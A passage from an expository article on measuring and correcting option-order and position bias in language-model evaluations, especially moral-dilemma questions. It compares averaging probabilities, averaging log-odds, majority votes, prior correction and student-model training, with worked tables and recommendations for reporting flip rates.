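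Closed models often return only text, so researchers have to estimate answer probabilities by sampling many replies. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each prompt from gpt-3.5-turbo, or 400 for a four-option question shown in four rotations. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, describe a method that needs fewer replies and draws a new random order for each one. With enough replies, the share choosing each option approaches its average over all 24 orders.

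A majority vote is simpler than averaging probabilities. The researcher records one answer per order and picks the most common, which ignores how close each choice was. Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four orders of the radiator question, so "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical" would tie with one vote each. But in the three orders where "heat" was not option A, the model still gave it probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and nearly all the rest went to option A. Averaging the probabilities therefore picks "heat", the correct answer.

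### A preference that fades from the average

Return to the nurse, and suppose that a model leans slightly towards reporting the colleague, with a gap of 0.5. Without any pull, it would choose "report" with probability 0.62 in both orders. The table shows what happens as the pull grows, and adds a model with a much firmer stance:

| Gap | Pull | "Report" in the favoured place | "Report" in the other place | Average of probabilities | Probability without the pull |
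|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

In the third row, the model has the same stance as in the first but looks indifferent. In the last row, its stance is four times as strong, but the average is almost the same as for a slight lean with a pull of 2.

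The average still falls on the correct side of 0.5 in every row, as it always does with two options and a constant pull. It therefore preserves the direction of the stance but not its strength. If the model gives its more likely answer in each order, a majority vote loses the direction too whenever the pull is larger than the gap, because the vote is tied.

Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023 that averaging over rotations of the option order made the models' answers much less one-sided. They interpreted this as a sign of more deliberate, moderately confident predictions. The table suggests a less favorable explanation, because averaging two confident but contradictory answers also gives a figure near the middle.

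### Averaging log-odds

Researchers who have the probabilities can avoid this flattening by averaging log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the gap-and-pull model, they equal the gap plus or minus the pull. In the second row of the table, they are 2.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 0.5, the original gap, which converts back to a probability of 0.62.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this for any number of options in *AnyJev Technical Report*. They assume that an option's score is the sum of a content part and a position part. Over a full set of rotations, every option occupies every position once, so the position parts add up to the same total for each option. That shared total cancels when the scores are converted back to probabilities, leaving only the effect of content. Averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't isolate content in this way.

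The difference also matters when researchers build a ranking from pairs. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that probabilities averaged over both orders generally don't fit a single set of scores if the model has a position preference. For example, suppose three wrongs are spaced one unit apart on a model's scale and the position pull is 2. The averaged probabilities are 0.61 for each neighbouring pair and 0.74 for the two ends. As log-odds, these are 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, so the two short distances don't add up to the long one. A ranking based on these averages would distort how much worse the model considers one wrong than another.

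Cai and colleagues also show that researchers can sometimes estimate the pull towards the first place without asking about any pair twice. Suppose a model compares theft with lying, lying with cruelty, and cruelty with theft, with the wrongs presented in that order. The content differences cancel around the loop, so the three log-odds of choosing the first option add up to three times the pull. This method doesn't work on a test in which every dilemma has its own pair of options, shown in one order, because the pairs don't form a loop.

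Log-odds are hard to estimate from written replies. With a gap of 0.5, a pull of 4 and ten replies in each order, there is about a two-thirds chance that all twenty replies would follow position. The estimated probabilities of reporting would then be 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which have infinite log-odds, and the replies would not show the lean towards reporting.

Averaging also fails if the effects of position and content don't simply add. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two tasks with 20 options each, sorting bank queries and newsgroup posts. Before averaging, reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of items in both tasks, averaged over eleven models. After averaging log-probabilities over the 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% and 18% of answers. Both figures would have been zero if the effects were exactly additive. One possible reason is that rotation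 mostly leaves the same options next to each other, and a model may process an option differently depending on its neighbours.

On a task with two options, the figure fell from 18% to zero, but this was guaranteed. Two options have only two possible orders, and the rotations include both, so reversing the list produces the same two prompts and the same average. The drop is therefore not evidence that the remaining preference reflects content alone.

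A position preference that varies between questions is less of a problem, as long as it is equally strong in both orders of the same question. Davidson and colleagues found that position preferences grew with the combined length of the answers. Swapping two answers doesn't change their combined length, so averaging over both orders would still cancel a preference that depends only on that length. It would not cancel the preference of a model that favours the first option only when it is the longer one, because that preference would change with the swap.

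### What a balanced average establishes

If a model's preference for a position is constant, averaging over a balanced set of option orders does not favour any option because of its position. Averaging is therefore much better than a single fixed order for comparing one model's support for different actions.

The model still has the preference after researchers average over the two orders. When asked about the nurse, the model in the second row answers "report" 92% of the time in one order and 18% in the other.

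How well the average reflects the model's stance depends on how strongly the model favors an option's position. If that preference is weak, the averaged probability is close to what it would be without the preference. If it is strong, the researcher needs to average log-odds instead and have some reason to think that the effects of position and content are additive on that scale. Even then, balancing the order leaves other influences in place, such as the verdict attachment that Huang could detect only with neutral codes.

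These limits matter most for comparisons between small and large models. Suppose both have a gap of 2 on the nurse case, but the small one has a pull of 4 and the large one a pull of 0.5. Their averaged probabilities are 0.56 and 0.87. On a chart of these averages, larger models would appear to hold firmer moral views, when the only difference is a weaker position preference. The nearly uniform survey answers of the smallest base models are ambiguous for the same reason.

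Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more confident preferences, but they combined the answers from both option orders before fitting their model of what each system values. A weaker preference for an option's position or label would raise the combined confidence, just as a wider gap between the values of the two options would. This measure alone therefore can't show that larger models have more definite values.

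Average accuracy can also hide order effects entirely. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a probability for each listed option without writing any text. On six tasks with ordered rating scales, randomizing the original option order changed each model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the three KEV models, with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, gave the same answer under two random orders on only 59%, 58% and 60% of items. Gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out, and the larger models were hardly more stable than the smallest.

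### Always "A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging the two option orders equally. They argue that a model without a preference must still choose when the prompt allows only "A" or "B", and that always answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference. On this view, the 50–50 average is correct, and the table above attributes to such models a hidden stance they don't have.

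They offer three pieces of evidence. First, GPT-4o switched from choosing the car to choosing the money as the sum rose, and at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. Second, in a small sample of pairs on which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o mostly answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "B". Third, across many models, a scale of values fitted to answers from both orders predicted new choices markedly better than one fitted without combining them.

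A constant pull would also produce all three results. It decides the answer only when the gap between the options is small. Because it always works in the same direction, combining both orders removes its effect on which option seems better, so predictions should improve whether or not the model is indifferent. The evidence supports averaging for ranking options, but it doesn't show that "always A" means indifference.

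Further tests could separate the explanations:

- **Small changes in the stakes.** If GPT-4o is indifferent between a car and any sum from $2,000 to $4,000, its averaged log-odds should stay at zero over that range. If a pull is covering a real preference, they should move steadily towards the money as the sum rises, even while the model keeps answering "A".
- **A "no preference" option.** An indifferent model should choose it for the pairs on which it otherwise answers "A" twice. A model that follows the letter would often keep choosing an action. This test has a weakness, since a model might also use the new option to avoid a sensitive question.
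- **Separate ratings.** If the model rates each option alone and gives them clearly different scores, it is probably not indifferent between them.

Some results count against indifference as a general explanation. Phi-3-mini always answered "A" to the radiator question, but its probabilities showed a clear preference for "heat". In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning must have answered "no" to both wordings at least 91% of the time, although its ratings of the two courses of action differed widely on some dilemmas. The second result concerns answer words, so it may not apply to letters.

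A model may plausibly be indifferent on individual questions, such as the choice between an athlete and a large person, and 50–50 is then the right summary. But a strong preference for one option position or label also averages to 50–50, so the average can't distinguish the two cases.

### Fewer flips can mean the same wrong answer

Factual tests show what correction methods do to answers, because researchers can check whether a newly stable answer is right. Ok and colleagues compared two methods on tests with at least three options. Prior correction estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that out of its probabilities. The other method asks a question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities, which has the same effect as averaging their logarithms. The flip-rate and skew figures below are typical percentage changes (geometric means),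 and the last two columns are changes in percentage points:

| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range (points) | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| Prior correction | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Prior correction stopped flips on 3.5% of questions but started them on 2.7%, so it mainly spread the remaining flips more evenly over the answer letters. The two methods look similar when compared only by accuracy range.

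Combining an order with its reverse reduced flips, but about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was the one the model had already chosen most often.

Reversal also cancels only part of a letter preference. In a four-option list, reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D disappears, but a preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. For a typical model on these tests, about half of the letter preference remained.

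Nobody can check whether the settled answer to a moral question is right, so a fall in the flip rate is even easier to misread. Some methods guarantee a fall without making the model any less sensitive to order. Ok and colleagues point out that a majority vote over a fixed set of orders has a flip rate of zero by construction. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, which would also give the same result for any original order.

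Human ratings can provide an outside check on models that grade texts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories and news summaries by choosing from a list of five grades. Each model scored every text ten times, with the grades in a fixed order, in random orders or in a balanced set of orders. Balanced orders brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings than the fixed order did in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement came mainly from models with a strong position preference. The correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.08 for the smaller GPT-OSS model and by only about 0.02 for the larger one.

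Random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations. Averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the gain. The strength of the preference varied more with model family than with size. The smaller GPT-OSS model (20 billion parameters) was more biased than the larger one (120 billion), but Gemma 3 27B chose the last grade more often than Gemma 3 12B, on 31% of the summaries compared with 24%. A model with no preference would choose it on 20%.

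### Correcting the probabilities or training a new model

Order averaging multiplies the number of queries per question, so researchers have looked for corrections that need fewer. PriDe, a prior-correction method from Zheng and colleagues, runs only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in all rotations of the options. For each letter, it averages the log-probabilities over the rotations. Because every option appears under every letter once, the effect of content cancels out and the preference for letters remains. PriDe then divides the answer probabilities for all the other questions, which are run only once, by this estimate. With four options and a 5% share, this takes about 1.15 queries per question instead of 4.

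The saving depends on the preference being similar across questions. Suppose the estimated pull is 2, but the pull on the nurse case is 3 and the gap is 0.5. The correction leaves a pull of 1, which is larger than the gap, so the answer still flips. Davidson and colleagues' finding about length suggests that a correction estimated on short dilemmas would be too weak for long ones.

Liusie and colleagues measured how much a model's answers still depend on option order after a uniform correction, which adjusts the letter probabilities so that no letter has an overall advantage. Their measure compares the model's answer probabilities under two different orders, and runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. For Llama 2 7B on a reading test, the correction lowered this measure only from 0.67 to 0.58 and raised accuracy only from 61.2% to 61.9%. Averaging over all 24 orders raised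 accuracy to 68.3%.

Size had no consistent effect on order sensitivity in these older models. On the reading test, Llama 2 13B was less sensitive to order than the 7B version (0.43 against 0.67). In picking the more coherent of two summaries, the larger model was more sensitive in both families (0.38 against 0.30 for Llama 2, and 0.42 against 0.20 for Google's FlanT5).

Liusie and colleagues then trained small student models to reproduce a larger teacher model's averaged answers from a single option order. On the coherence task, a student with 330 million parameters scored 0.04 for sensitivity and 65.1% for accuracy. Its teacher, FlanT5 11B, scored 0.42 and 61.6% when given only one order. The reading test was too hard for the student alone. When it also received one of the teacher's answers to correct, its accuracy reached 68.1%, close to that of the teacher's averaged answers, but its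 sensitivity was still 0.25.

Unlike averaging, this training produces a model that is less sensitive to order. But the student learns to match the teacher's averaged probabilities. If the teacher has a gap of 0.5 and a pull of 4 on a dilemma, the target is 0.51, so a successful student would be close to indifferent even though the teacher leaned toward one option. Averaged log-odds would be a better target for moral questions if the teacher's probabilities are available.

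### What to print beside an averaged score

Ok and colleagues recommend publishing the flip rate and the skew together with accuracy. Moral questions have no accuracy to report, but the result for each order can take its place. These three invented models each answer 100 dilemmas like the nurse's in both orders, and each supports reporting the colleague 55% of the time on average:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
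|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for reporting | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Support when "report" comes first | 56% | 92% | 55% |
| Support when "report" comes second | 54% | 18% | 55% |
| Flip rate | 4% | 76% | 40% |
| Flips towards the first place | 3 of 4 | 75 of 76 | 20 of 40 |

The separate results for each option order are enough to show that Model 2 is unsteady, but Model 3 looks as steady as Model 1 until the flip rate is also reported. The direction of the flips then shows whether a model consistently favors one position or label, or changes its answer for other reasons.

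The report should also say whether the letters stayed in alphabetical order and, for sampled replies, how often answers change when the order stays the same. If Model 3's answers change about 40% of the time even in the same order, then order may have little to do with its flips.
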